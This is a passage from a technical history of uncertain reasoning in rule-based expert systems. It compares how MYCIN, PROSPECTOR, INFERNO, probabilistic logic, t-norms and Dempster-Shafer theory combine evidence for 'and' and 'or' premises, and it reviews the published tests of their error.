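He illustrates this with Max Henrion's example of news reports about the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and a newspaper all report that thousands have died. If each report has a CF of 0.6, the three combine to 0.94. If all three are based on the same telephone interview, they are worth little more than one report, but the parallel function still gives 0.94. Sequential combination also needs independence. It assumes that once we know whether a rule's premise is true, the evidence behind the premise gives no further information about the conclusion.

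Real rule bases were seldom trees. Van der Gaag's *A Conceptual Model for Inexact Reasoning in Rule-Based Systems* (1989) describes how to turn the network from an EMYCIN consultation into a tree by copying any node that several rules use. In one example, a fact f supports the hypothesis h directly through one rule and also helps to establish b, which supports h through another, so the tree contains f twice. Copying makes the sequence of calculations well defined, but the arithmetic then counts the copies of f as separate evidence.

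### The grouping advice and other replies

The MYCIN team's advice to put dependent findings into a single premise works if the laboratory is certain of the findings. The expert assigns one CF to the whole combination, and that CF can account for any degree of dependence among the findings.

The advice has a drawback, which the group argued over in February 1976. Victor Yu, who was writing the rules for meningitis, had split the evidence into many small rules, some with CFs as low as 0.05. He said he had separated conditions that earlier rules would have combined because he believed they were independent. William Clancey suspected that these were really pieces of larger rules, whose conclusions made sense only when the pieces fired together. Yu objected to joining them because he would need far more rules to cover the possible combinations and could not be sure he had covered them all. *Uncertainty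 and Evidential Support* prints the exchange.

A rule writer could also misjudge which findings belong together. The parallel function requires findings to be independent among patients who have the disease and among those who don't, but a physician is more likely to notice which findings tend to occur together in the clinic. Fever and rash tend to occur together, so a careful rule writer might put them in one premise, even though two separate rules would have handled them exactly.

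Grouping dependent findings into one premise solves the problem when the findings are certain. If they are uncertain, the program has to score the new premise by taking the minimum of its parts' scores, and the errors described above return.

MYCIN's premises were often certain, and the minimum is then exactly right. When the scores are changes in belief, though, a single uncertain condition makes it wrong. If A is now proved and B has a positive report, with priors of 0.5 as before, the probability of "A and B" rises from 0.25 to 0.9, which gives a likelihood ratio of 27 and a CF of 0.96. The minimum gives 0.89, which would be correct if A had been known from the beginning, because the premise would then have started at 0.5. The right score therefore depends on whether the program counts the proof of A as evidence or as background, and MYCIN had no way to record that distinction.

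Heckerman later softened his position on the operators. In 1986 he wrote that a system must avoid them to meet the requirements. In a later overview he wrote that, with the new definition of the CF, the functions for "and" and "or" are "close approximations to the axioms of probability", but he gave no figures or proof. He made the same claim for the sequential function, which he had seen no reason to retain in 1986.

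The two statements are compatible if one concerns strict consistency and the other the size of the error. In the worked example, though, the error is small only when both reports have arrived. With both reports, a rule of strength 0.7 would contribute 0.62 using the minimum and 0.65 using the exact score. With only one, it would contribute nothing using the minimum and 0.41 using the exact score. "Close" is therefore fair when all of a premise's conditions have strong support, but misleading when the evidence is incomplete.

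Shortliffe, one of the model's inventors, eventually accepted the theoretical criticism. He and his critic, Heckerman, wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which sets out the limitations of certainty factors and recommends a representation grounded in probability theory.

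## How much error the operators caused in tests

The two laboratory reports were a single example with convenient priors. In the mid-1980s, researchers generated many such problems by computer, solved them with the MYCIN and PROSPECTOR formulas, and compared the results with those of probability theory.

Measuring the error required a correct answer for evidence that was itself uncertain. Bayes' theorem applies when a condition turns out to be true or false, but not when its probability merely rises to 0.8. The tests therefore used minimum cross-entropy updating, which starts from a full table of probabilities for every combination of evidence and conclusion. Many revised tables can fit the evidence's new probabilities, and the method picks the one that departs least from the original. The revised table keeps the original pattern of dependence between the conditions. If A and B start out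 independent and their probabilities change to 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of "A and B" becomes 0.48.

This standard puts the minimum at a disadvantage when two findings share a source of doubt, such as a possible sample swap. In the earlier example, the true probability was 0.86, and the minimum (0.88) was closer to it than the product (0.78). Minimum cross-entropy would give the product there if the two findings were independent beforehand, because it uses only their separate probabilities. The tests therefore did not count the minimum's greater accuracy in the situation that suits it best.

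### PROSPECTOR on small networks

Yadrick and colleagues at McDonnell Douglas generated 800 networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. The two pieces of evidence were independent in 400 networks and associated in the other 400. The researchers then discarded every network with a counterintuitive pattern, such as a finding that supports the conclusion on its own but counts against it when the other finding is also present. PROSPECTOR's error on the discarded networks often exceeded 0.5. In the remaining 139 networks, each piece of evidence took the probabilities 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, giving 25 combinations per network and 3,475 cases in all.

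The team solved every case with the minimum ("and"), the maximum ("or") and PROSPECTOR's independence rule, and noted which one came closest for each network:

| Evidence | Networks | "And" best | "Or" best | Independence rule best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66 | 5 | 0 | 61 |
| Associated | 73 | 9 | 6 | 58 |

For independent evidence, the average error was 0.014, and the largest error in each network averaged 0.055. For associated evidence, these averages were 0.022 and 0.083. All four appear to describe the best rule for each network, so they don't include the error from using the minimum where another rule was better.

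The "and" rule did well when the conclusion H was about equally probable in all the cases where the premise E was false. A premise with two conditions, A and B, can fail in three ways (only A holds, only B holds, or neither), but PROSPECTOR uses one number, p(H|not E), for all three. Even small differences in the probability of H among the three cases made the independence rule more accurate.

In one of the team's own examples, two independent pieces of evidence each have a prior of 0.5. The conclusion has a probability of 0.1 if neither is true, 0.5 if one is, and 0.9 if both are. If the user says that both are certainly false, the correct answer is 0.1. The independence rule gives 0.16, while the "and" rule gives 0.37 because it has to use the average over the three cases in which at least one piece of evidence is false. This averaging causes all of the "and" rule's error here, since the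 minimum correctly gives the conjunction a probability of 0.

The test may also have put the "and" rule at a disadvantage. The team's formula for a false premise treats the two conditions as independent, whereas the minimum assumes maximum correlation. If their program set the premise's prior in the same way, that prior would be 0.25 in this example. But the minimum of the two conditions' priors is 0.5, so the rule would raise the conclusion's probability from 0.5 to 0.63 before the user had answered anything.

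The independence rule's error grew with the strength of the evidence. Yadrick and colleagues illustrate this with figures like those in PROSPECTOR's real mineral networks. Two independent signs have priors of 0.01 and 0.02, and the conclusion has a prior of 0.05. The signs raise the conclusion's probability to 0.6 and 0.7 separately and to 0.95 together. If the user gives each sign a probability of 0.5, the correct answer is 0.57, but the independence rule gives 0.84 and the maximum gives 0.35. The team remarks that strong evidence is probably what a builder cares about most.

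### MYCIN's minimum on a single premise

Wise applied the same standard to MYCIN, converting between certainty factors (CFs) and probabilities by the 1975 definition. In his tests of "and", A and B each had a prior probability of 0.5, so a CF of 0.8 means the probability has risen to 0.9, and a CF of −0.8 means it has fallen to 0.1. He varied how often A and B occur together. In the table below, the column for independent conditions follows from his figures for "or", with the signs reversed.

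| CF of A | CF of B | Minimum | Exact, if A and B tend to exclude each other | Exact, if independent | Exact, if they tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.50 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.99 | −0.96 | −0.89 |

When at least one CF is positive, the minimum overstates the effect of the evidence. When both are negative, it understates the effect, because it counts only one of two reasons to doubt the premise. The errors in the lower two rows are larger, but they would not have changed what MYCIN did, because every figure in those rows is negative and the program would have skipped the rule whichever figure it used. In the top row, where the rule fires, the minimum is too high by at most 0.05.

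The two laboratory reports seemed to show the opposite bias, with a minimum of 0.89 against an exact CF of 0.92. Yet the situation is the same as in Wise's independent case, since each report raises the probability of a condition from 0.5 to 0.9. The results differ because the CFs are defined differently. The minimum gives the premise a probability of 0.85 under the 1975 definition and 0.75 under Heckerman's, which uses the likelihood ratio. The correct probability is 0.81. So whether MYCIN's "and" gave values that were too high or too low depends on what the experts meant by their numbers, and they probably did not all mean the same thing.

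A much larger error can arise when one condition has no new evidence. Wise imagines a premise in which condition A is initially almost certain and the other conditions are very improbable. Evidence then proves every condition except A. Because A has no new evidence, its CF is still 0, so the minimum is 0 and the rule has no effect, although the premise has gone from nearly impossible to nearly certain.

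For "or", the maximum was too low when both conditions had support. With two independent conditions at 0.8, it gives 0.8 where the exact CF is 0.96. MYCIN's parallel function gives 0.96, and Wise proves that it always equals the exact "or" of two independent conditions with positive CFs, whatever their priors. MYCIN's rule language encouraged rule writers to split an "or" into several rules, and this evidence suggests that splitting sometimes helped, at least for rules that conclude with certainty. But for two conditions at −0.8, the parallel function gives −0.96 where the exact CF is −0.75.

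### Errors that cancel

Wise then built 36 whole rule sets, each with one to twelve rules, and scored each on 16 to 256 combinations of inputs. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with minimum cross-entropy, 0 means the error expected from random guessing, and −1 means the largest possible error.

On the rule sets Wise reports, MYCIN's formulas scored between 0.52 and 0.998, with the worst result on two rules that bear on the same conclusion. Wise also tested a modified MYCIN that differed only when a premise was probably false, in which case it lowered belief in the conclusion instead of ignoring the rule. This version scored 0.997 on the same two rules, so nearly all of MYCIN's loss there came from ignoring false premises.

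The modified version was nevertheless worse overall. Its lowest scores were 0.14, 0.13 and 0.01, all on single rules with three conditions, and the original MYCIN did well on these. When some conditions have support and others have evidence against them, the minimum uses only the least supported one. The original program ignored the resulting negative score, while the modified one adjusted its conclusion too much in response. Ignoring negative scores had therefore masked the error from the minimum, and a builder who corrected only that more obvious fault would have made the program less accurate.

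A formula that assumes conditional independence was the most robust, with a worst score of 0.64. The other methods, including PROSPECTOR's and fuzzy sets, did worse than random guessing on at least some rule sets.

### The 1975 simulation

Shortliffe and Buchanan had tested their model when they first published it. They invented data on several hundred patients and compared each hypothesis's certainty factor (CF), calculated directly from the definition, with the CF that their functions produced. The two values agreed fairly well in most cases. The gap grew as the program combined more pieces of evidence, and it was largest when findings depended strongly on one another.

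This was a test of parallel combination, which merges separate findings about one hypothesis, so it did not use the minimum or the maximum.

Using MYCIN's published data, Wise fitted a line to the program's certainty factors against the correct values and found that MYCIN responded to evidence with only about 51% of the correct strength. The line explained 74% of the variation. Since he had found that the parallel function tends to exaggerate, he conjectured that "and", "or" and chaining caused the shortfall, and he advised anyone improving MYCIN to start with them.

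If his data came from the 1975 simulation, as seems likely, the conjecture cannot be right. The parallel function can produce such a shortfall on its own. In the example of 1,000 people, fever has a CF of 0.41 on the 1975 definition and rash has one of 0.29. MYCIN's parallel function would combine them into 0.58. Together, the two findings raise the probability of disease from 0.10 to 0.82, which is a CF of 0.80. The function's result is less than three-quarters of that, even though the findings are conditionally independent and no "and" is involved.

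### Tuning the numbers

In all these tests, the numbers in the rules came from definitions. Builders of real systems instead adjusted the numbers until the program gave good answers, which might compensate for a crude formula. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, a reissue of a 1987 paper, tuned each method in this way. They generated 109 networks with two pieces of evidence, and for each network a search procedure found the numbers that brought the method closest to the minimum cross-entropy answers over 25 combinations of evidence.

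The methods were MYCIN's parallel function, PROSPECTOR's independence rule, a linear equation, and a model that stores the conclusion's probability for each of the four combinations of evidence and weights those probabilities as if the evidence were independent. The team expected the linear equation to perform worst.

| Method | Numbers to set | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
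| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

MYCIN and PROSPECTOR matched the linear equation on average and also failed on the same networks. All three were accurate when the effects of the two pieces of evidence add up, so that

p(C|both) = p(C|only the first) + p(C|only the second) − p(C|neither)

and their error was about 0.12 times the gap between the two sides. In a true "and", the conclusion might have a probability of 0.9 when both conditions hold and 0.1 otherwise. The right-hand side is then 0.1, the gap is 0.8, and the error is about 0.10, roughly twice the average.

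The experiment did not include the minimum and maximum. The team noted that adding them might have helped MYCIN and PROSPECTOR but would have required estimating more numbers. The result shows why a system needs some operator for "and", since parallel combination cannot imitate one however carefully the builder tunes it, but it does not show whether the minimum is a good choice. *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance* (Wise, 2013) reports a similar result for several common systems, which after tuning were no more accurate on average than linear regression. Even with priors chosen to favour them, these systems did worse than a simple model that treats the inputs as independent.

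### People building the systems

A search procedure can find the best numbers for a method, but people may not. *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues, 2013, a reissue of a 1989 paper) reports an experiment in which people built the systems. Sixty volunteers from McDonnell Douglas first learned to diagnose an imaginary machine. They saw a temperature and a pressure, guessed whether the machine was malfunctioning, and then learned the right answer. Each volunteer trained until they got about 85% right over twenty trials in a row, close to the best that anyone could do. The researchers then randomly assigned ten people to each of six methods and asked them to build a small expert system, test it on readings of their choice and adjust it until they were satisfied.

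The machine followed an "and". A malfunction had a probability of 0.9 when both readings were high, 0.2 when only one was and 0.1 when neither was. Each finished system diagnosed thirty new cases. The proportions of correct diagnoses were as follows:

| Method | Both readings high or both normal | One high, one normal |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Independence model | 0.87 | 0.74 |
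| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When the two readings agreed, all the methods did about equally well. When the readings conflicted, EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR did worse than a coin toss because they kept predicting malfunctions. Their results on conflicting readings were significantly worse than any method's results on agreeing ones.

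The minimum probably did not cause the errors. If the temperature is high but the pressure is normal, the minimum gives a low score to a rule that requires both to be high, so the rule should not fire, which is correct. But EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR also allowed simple rules such as "if the temperature is high, the machine is malfunctioning", and those still fire. Vaughan and colleagues traced the errors to numbers that the volunteers had set too high. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the EMYCIN group's figures for the two kinds of conflicting case averaged 0.81 and 0.59, and the PROSPECTOR group's 0.80 and 0.71. No other group averaged more than 0.50. These high figures did not reflect the volunteers' own judgment, since during training the two groups were no more inclined than the others to guess "malfunction" when the readings conflicted. Systems with explicit rules for the conflicting cases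 were mostly less accurate than those without.

People seem to have had trouble seeing how several rules would interact. With each method, at least one person built a very accurate system, so the formulas did not make good performance impossible. The fuzzy systems' 0.57 is also weak evidence about Zadeh's minimum. The team's fuzzy method allowed "and" rules, but it also asked each volunteer to define what counted as a high temperature or pressure with eight numbers per reading, and the team did not separate the effect of the operator from that of the definitions.

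### Tests on medical cases

Two comparisons in medicine used far larger knowledge bases, and both concern merging evidence. The developers of Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, tried several ways of handling uncertainty. Heckerman (2019), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, recalls that simple Bayes, the method certainty factors were meant to improve on, diagnosed more accurately than either the certainty-factor model or Dempster-Shafer theory. His experiment appeared in 1988 as *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013). Instead of the full certainty-factor model, it tested updating by odds, which rests on the same independence assumptions as parallel combination.

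Heckerman and Shwe (2013), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, first published in 1993, compared three models on twenty difficult published cases in internal medicine, whose true diagnoses came from autopsies. The knowledge base covered 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. One model, mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's parallel combination, greatly overestimated the probabilities of diseases. In the first case, it gave 43 of the 50 leading candidates a probability above 0.5, although the patient had four disorders. A model in which diseases compete to explain the same findings put only five above 0.5, and it agreed best with the autopsies overall, though still far from perfectly. Parallel combination counts each finding fully toward every disease it supports, even when another disease already explains it.

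### Changing MYCIN's numbers

The experiment closest to MYCIN's actual work left the formulas alone and changed the certainty factors in the rules. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with every rule's CF rounded to a coarser scale. With five steps, for instance, the only positive CFs available were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports how many of the ten cases came out differently:

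| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a changed list of organisms | Cases with a changed therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Every case with a changed therapy also had a changed list of organisms. With three steps, which can move a CF by up to 0.17, five of the ten lists of suspected organisms changed but only one patient's therapy did. With two steps, nine lists changed, but seven patients still got the same drugs. The chapter attributes this stability to the fact that one antibiotic covers many organisms. The results for the list of organisms were slightly better with four steps than with five, but with only ten cases this may be chance.

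The MYCIN group had disagreed about this sensitivity for years. In February 1976, Clancey told his colleagues he had shown that changing a rule's CF by up to 0.2 did not affect which rules fired, as long as the CF stayed above the 0.2 threshold. Below it, he expected small changes to matter a great deal. Victor Yu, whose meningitis rules included many such small CFs, replied that the system was certainly sensitive to changes in his rules. The 1979 experiment used meningitis cases, and its results support Clancey's claim more for therapy than for the list of organisms.

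Clancey and Cooper's results are only partial evidence about the minimum. A rule contributes its own strength multiplied by its premise's score, so an error in either has the same effect. If a premise should score 0.5 and the minimum gives it 0.6, a rule of strength 0.7 contributes 0.42 instead of 0.35, the same as a rule of strength 0.84 with the correct premise score. Clancey and Cooper's coarser scales introduced errors of about that size, and the therapy mostly stayed the same. But rounding raises some CFs and lowers others, so the errors partly cancel. The minimum's errors on well-supported premises tend to go in the same direction in every rule, so they could accumulate. The minimum's worst failure is to keep a rule from contributing at all because one condition has no new evidence, and rounding a strong rule's CF cannot have that effect.

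The minimum also had few chances to cause error in MYCIN, because the system's chains of reasoning were short and its premises were often certain. According to the MYCIN team, a single rule often settled a conclusion, so even parallel combination mattered for only a few key questions. Any remaining error affected the advice only if it changed the choice of drug.

MYCIN's good reputation rests on its treatment advice. Clancey and Cooper's ten cases came from the program's formal evaluation, in which, according to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, eight impartial judges rated its recommendations above those of eight human prescribers, including five members of the Stanford medical faculty. Because the judges were assessing treatment, the program could satisfy them even if it ranked the organisms somewhat wrongly. Measuring the error caused by the minimum would have required rerunning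 the cases with a different "and", but Clancey and Cooper kept the minimum in every run.

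## Other operators for uncertain "and" and "or"

A system builder can replace the minimum and maximum with other operators and still keep separate rules. These operators differ in how much information the expert must supply and in what they assume about the conditions. To compare them, suppose a rule has two conditions, A and B, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7. The minimum gives 0.7 for "A and B", and the maximum gives 0.8 for "A or B". The comparison uses probabilities instead of certainty factors because, as the laboratory example showed, no function of two certainty factors alone can be right for every prior.

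### Multiplying the scores

The product gives "A and B" 0.56, and the corresponding operator for "or", the probabilistic sum, gives "A or B" 0.94. Neither needs another number from the expert, and both are exact if A and B are independent in the case at hand.

Two conditions can be associated in the population and still come close to passing that test for one patient. *Modifiable Combining Functions* (Cohen, Shafer and Shenoy, 1987) discusses a rule that diagnoses angina from a typical episode of chest pain and risk factors for heart disease. The two tend to occur together, but the program's uncertainty about a particular patient comes from that patient's story, and the uncertainty about the episode may well be independent of the uncertainty about the risk factors.

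This defence is only partly right. In the example of 1,000 people, fever and rash are associated. Suppose that separate, imperfect reports bring their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.7 for one patient. The association remains, because each report only rescales the rows or columns of the table, and the probability of both is 0.60. The product, 0.56, is too low by 0.04, and the minimum, 0.70, is too high by 0.10.

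The product is least accurate when two conditions state the same fact. If a rule lists "grows in chains" and "forms chains" as separate conditions, each at 0.7, the product gives 0.49 for the "and" and the probabilistic sum gives 0.91 for the "or". The right answer in both cases is 0.7, which the minimum and maximum give. The duplication may not be visible in the wording, since two conditions can come from different rules that rely on the same laboratory report. Quinlan observed that such shared evidence is usual in practical networks.

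Switching from the minimum to the product would also block some rules that used to fire, unless the threshold were lowered too. Three conditions at 0.58 have a minimum of 0.58 but a product of 0.195, which is just below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2.

Wise and Henrion defended independence as the assumption that adds the least information. Quinlan had already objected that this principle's answer depends on the wording of the problem. The principle gives a statement about which nothing is known a probability of 0.5, but if the builder writes the same statement as an "and" of two unknown parts, its probability becomes 0.25.

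### A table for each premise

The product treats a rule as all or nothing, whereas an expert often thinks that one condition without the other is worth something. Cohen and colleagues proposed asking the expert for a degree of belief in the conclusion for each yes-or-no combination of conditions. In their angina example the four answers are as follows:

| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical episode | 1.0 | 0.95 |
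| Untypical episode | 0.25 | 0 |

If the episode is typical with probability 0.8 and the patient is at risk with probability 0.7, the program weights each answer by the probability of its combination:

1.0 × 0.56 + 0.95 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.14 + 0 × 0.06 = 0.82

The weights still assume independence. With 1 in the first cell and 0 in the other three, the formula is the product, and with 1 in the first three cells and 0 in the last, it is the probabilistic sum. The independence model that came out far ahead in the 1987 tuning experiment used the same formula. The table also removes a defect of PROSPECTOR's "and", which used a single number for all the ways a premise can fail.

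Unlike ordinary probability, the method lets the expert override a calculated value. For a half-typical episode (0.5) and fairly strong risk factors (0.75), the formula gives 0.59. If the expert thinks 0.75 is right, the builder changes only that cell of a finer table, because changing the formula could alter conclusions throughout the system.

Cohen and colleagues admit that once someone has edited individual cells, it is unclear how to still interpret the results as probabilities. They also interpolated on log-odds, after moving the extreme answers to 0.99 and 0.01, because an expert might feel nearly sure well before the evidence is complete. On that scale, the same patient gets about 0.95 instead of 0.82. The number of answers needed doubles with each condition, so a premise with ten conditions needs 1,024 answers.

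### Keeping the whole range

Quinlan objected to PROSPECTOR's pair of operators because the minimum is the most optimistic estimate of an "and", while the maximum is the most pessimistic estimate of an "or". He suggested that, to be consistent, the "or" might also need to be optimistic, which would make it the sum of the two probabilities, capped at 1.

That repair would make things worse. The minimum and the maximum both follow from assuming that A and B overlap as much as possible. If A and B have probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, the minimum and maximum add up to 1.5, as the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" must. Quinlan's alternative would give a total of 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, because its "and" would assume the greatest overlap and its "or" the least.

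His own system, INFERNO, avoids the choice by storing two numbers for every statement, a lower bound on the probability that it is true and a lower bound on the probability that it is false. With A at 0.8 and B at 0.7, the Fréchet bounds put the probability of "A and B" between 0.5 and 0.7. If the user declares that A and B are independent, INFERNO gives exactly 0.56. If the user declares that two statements exclude each other, it adds their probabilities to get the probability of the "or". INFERNO makes these assumptions only for the sets of statements the user specifies.

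A rule in INFERNO is also a bound. "E enables H with strength 0.7" means that the probability of H given E is at least 0.7. The rule sets a lower bound on the probability of H but no upper bound, so if the probability of E is between 0.5 and 0.7, the probability of H can be anywhere from 0.35 to 1. To get an upper bound, the expert has to supply a second strength for the case where E is false.

Suppose each rule in a chain makes its conclusion at least 0.7 probable if the premise is true and at most 0.1 probable if it is false. The middle column below shows INFERNO's ranges. The last column shows the results if 0.7 and 0.1 were exact values instead of bounds.

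| Statement | Strengths are bounds | Strengths are exact |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Conclusion of the first rule | 0.35 to 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| Conclusion of the second rule | 0.25 to 0.76 | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| Conclusion of the third rule | 0.17 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.35 |

After three rules, INFERNO's range is three times as wide as it was at the start. The range widens because each rule adds uncertainty about its own strength, not because of the "and". With exact strengths, each rule would shrink the range to 0.6 of its previous width, but using exact strengths requires the same independence assumption as MYCIN's chaining.

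A program also has to act on the ranges. With a threshold of 0.2, it can accept a conclusion with a range of 0.35 to 0.73, but the threshold doesn't determine whether it should accept one with a range of 0.17 to 0.78, which includes 0.2.

The ranges do expose contradictions in the input. If a statement's lower bound rises above its upper bound, INFERNO looks for the smallest changes that would remove the conflict. Quinlan tried this on an oil-rig fault that had been given to AL/X, a system related to PROSPECTOR. AL/X had accepted the inputs, as it would any combination of answers. INFERNO found them inconsistent, and its first suggestion was to raise from 0 to 0.204 the probability that a test of the pressure controller had shown a problem. With that change, it put the probability of the leading explanation, the closing of a particular valve, between 0.80 and 0.88, whereas AL/X had given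 0.91. Both results would support the same diagnosis. AL/X's figure lies outside INFERNO's range, but this does not prove that AL/X was wrong, because the two programs no longer had the same inputs.

Quinlan concedes that INFERNO's ranges are correct but not always as narrow as they could be. For example, if A has a probability of 0.8, "A enables B" has a strength of 0.7, and the user has declared A and B independent, then B must have a probability of at least 0.7 whether or not A is true. INFERNO uses the declaration only in the "and" where the user made it, so it derives a lower bound of only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

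INFERNO's treatment of exceptions is a more serious problem. For a Bayesian, the streptococcus rule describes organisms in general, so a later test can show that a particular organism is among the 30% that match the three findings but aren't streptococcus. INFERNO treats the rule as a constraint on every case, so it reports a contradiction if the three findings are certain and another test rules out streptococcus. This seems wrong for rules of thumb, which most expert rules are.

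In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) showed how to find the narrowest possible range for a conclusion's probability. His method assigns an unknown probability to each consistent combination of true and false values for the statements involved. The known probabilities give equations that these unknowns must satisfy, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the lowest and highest probability the conclusion can have.

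If A has probability 0.8, B has probability 0.7 and the rule "if A and B, then H" has probability 0.9, then the probability of H is between 0.4 and 0.9. The rule is false only when A and B are true and H is false, so that case has probability 0.1. "A and B" has probability at least 0.5, and subtracting 0.1 gives the lower bound of 0.4 for H. The upper bound is 0.9 because the rule is true whenever H is.

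The 0.9 here is the probability that the statement "if P, then Q" is true. This differs from a rule strength in MYCIN's sense because Nilsson counts the statement as true whenever P is false. If P has a probability of 0.5 and Q is true in 70% of the cases where P is true, the statement has a probability of 0.85. A builder who entered the expert's 0.7 as the probability of the statement would get a range of 0.2 to 0.7 for the probability of Q, when the correct range is 0.35 to 0.85.

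Nilsson acknowledged that realistic problems are usually much too large to solve directly, since twenty unrelated statements have over a million combinations of truth values. He also noted that the bounds get much looser as the inputs become less certain. To get one number, he considered the maximum-entropy solution and an approximation that, for a single rule, falls exactly midway between the bounds. Both methods add an assumption that the bounds avoid.

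Frisch and Haddawy (1992), in *Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, also object that Nilsson's procedure gives no answer until the whole calculation is finished and produces no line of reasoning that a person could follow. Their alternative allows conditional probabilities and reasons step by step. Each derivation yields a valid range for a probability, so the program can keep only the part that all the ranges share. In their example, one derivation gives A a probability of at least 0.2 and another gives it a probability of at most 0.6, so the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which is the best possible answer. The user can stop the program at any time and still have a correct range. This method would have suited a system like MYCIN better than Nilsson's, because MYCIN's users could ask why it had reached a conclusion.

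### Choosing an operator for each rule

A builder who wants single numbers can still avoid using one operator everywhere. The t-norms between the Łukasiewicz operator and the minimum cover the whole range from 0.5 to 0.7, and Bonissone and Decker list two that lie between the familiar three:

| "And" | Formula | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.50 |
| First intermediate | ab / (2 − (a + b − ab)) | 0.53 |
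| Product | ab | 0.56 |
| Second intermediate | ab / (a + b − ab) | 0.60 |
| Minimum | lower of a and b | 0.70 |

They asked how many such operators a builder needs. Reasoning that people are unwilling to give precise probabilities, they used verbal scales with terms such as "small chance" and "most likely". Each term stood for a fuzzy range of numbers, and they adapted most of these ranges from a psychological study of how people use such phrases. They applied nine t-norms to every pair of terms and rounded each result to the nearest term on the scale.

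On a scale of five terms, the nine operators fell into three groups, and operators in the same group gave identical results. The product and the minimum disagreed on only two of the fifteen pairs. With nine terms, three operators were still enough if the builder tolerated differences in up to 15.5% of the pairs. With thirteen terms, five were needed. Since people probably cannot use more than nine levels consistently, Bonissone and Decker concluded that the Łukasiewicz operator, the product and the minimum are enough in practice.

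This fits the MYCIN experiment in which coarser certainty factors seldom changed the therapy, but it applies only to a single "and" of two conditions. The three operators' results differ much more in premises with many conditions, and no sensible verbal scale would hide the difference.

Bonissone later built the idea into a program called RUM. In *RUM*, he describes the program's five t-norm calculi and a control layer that selects one for each context, using local knowledge that the programmer supplies. He tested it on naval and aerial surveillance tasks, such as matching reports to tracks and identifying vessels. *Integrating Case-Based and Rule-Based Reasoning* (2013) ranks the five from the most conservative, the Łukasiewicz operator, to the most liberal, the minimum.

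So the programmer supplies the missing information about dependence, but the guidance on how to do so is mixed. *Reasoning system for reasoning with uncertainty*, a General Electric patent on the method, bases the choice of operator for merging rules on how the rules are correlated. It uses the probabilistic sum if they are uncorrelated, the maximum if they are correlated, and a function in between for intermediate cases. For "and", however, it describes the choice as one between conservative and less conservative attitudes to uncertainty. This is a weaker basis, because whether A and B overlap is a fact about the patient or the ship. A cautious programmer who picks the Łukasiewicz operator in effect asserts that A and B overlap as little as possible.

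The intermediate operators have another defect if one reads the scores as probabilities. The partner of the second intermediate "and" gives "A or B" 0.86, and 0.60 + 0.86 is 1.46 instead of 1.5. Frank's family of t-norms, named after the mathematician who described it in 1979, keeps the total right. It has one parameter, s, which can be any positive number other than 1:

"A and B" = log_s [1 + (s^a − 1)(s^b − 1) / (s − 1)]

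As s approaches 0 the result approaches the minimum, as it approaches 1 the result approaches the product, and as it grows without limit the result approaches the Łukasiewicz value. For A at 0.8 and B at 0.7:

| s | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Close to 1 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 1.00 |

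Hardly any expert could say whether two findings have an s of 0.01 or 0.1, so the parameter has to be estimated from data. In the example of 1,000 people, the counts for fever and rash correspond to an s of about 0.07. If reports on a new patient raise the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.7, Frank's formula with that s gives 0.61, close to the correct answer of 0.60. The estimated s works well for this patient, but one example does not show that it would work as well in other cases.

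Someone who has counted the patients with both symptoms can use the counts directly, so the parameter s is useful only as a compact way to store them. One parameter is not enough for longer premises, because chaining a Frank operator through ten conditions uses the same s throughout, while the ten conditions form 45 pairs whose dependence may all differ.

### Belief functions

The theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s changes what the scores mean. If evidence supports A to degree 0.8, the remaining 0.2 can stay uncommitted, as MYCIN's experts had wanted, and need not count as support for "not A".

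Dempster-Shafer theory distributes a total mass of 1 over statements, including vague ones such as "the organism is one of these three". The belief in a statement is the sum of the masses on all statements that imply it. Its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its negation. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, describe how MYCIN could use the theory.

Let one laboratory report put mass 0.8 on A and leave 0.2 uncommitted, and let another put 0.7 on B and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass in the first report by each mass in the second and assigns the product to whatever the two statements jointly say:

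| | B (0.7) | Uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.8) | A and B: 0.56 | A: 0.24 |
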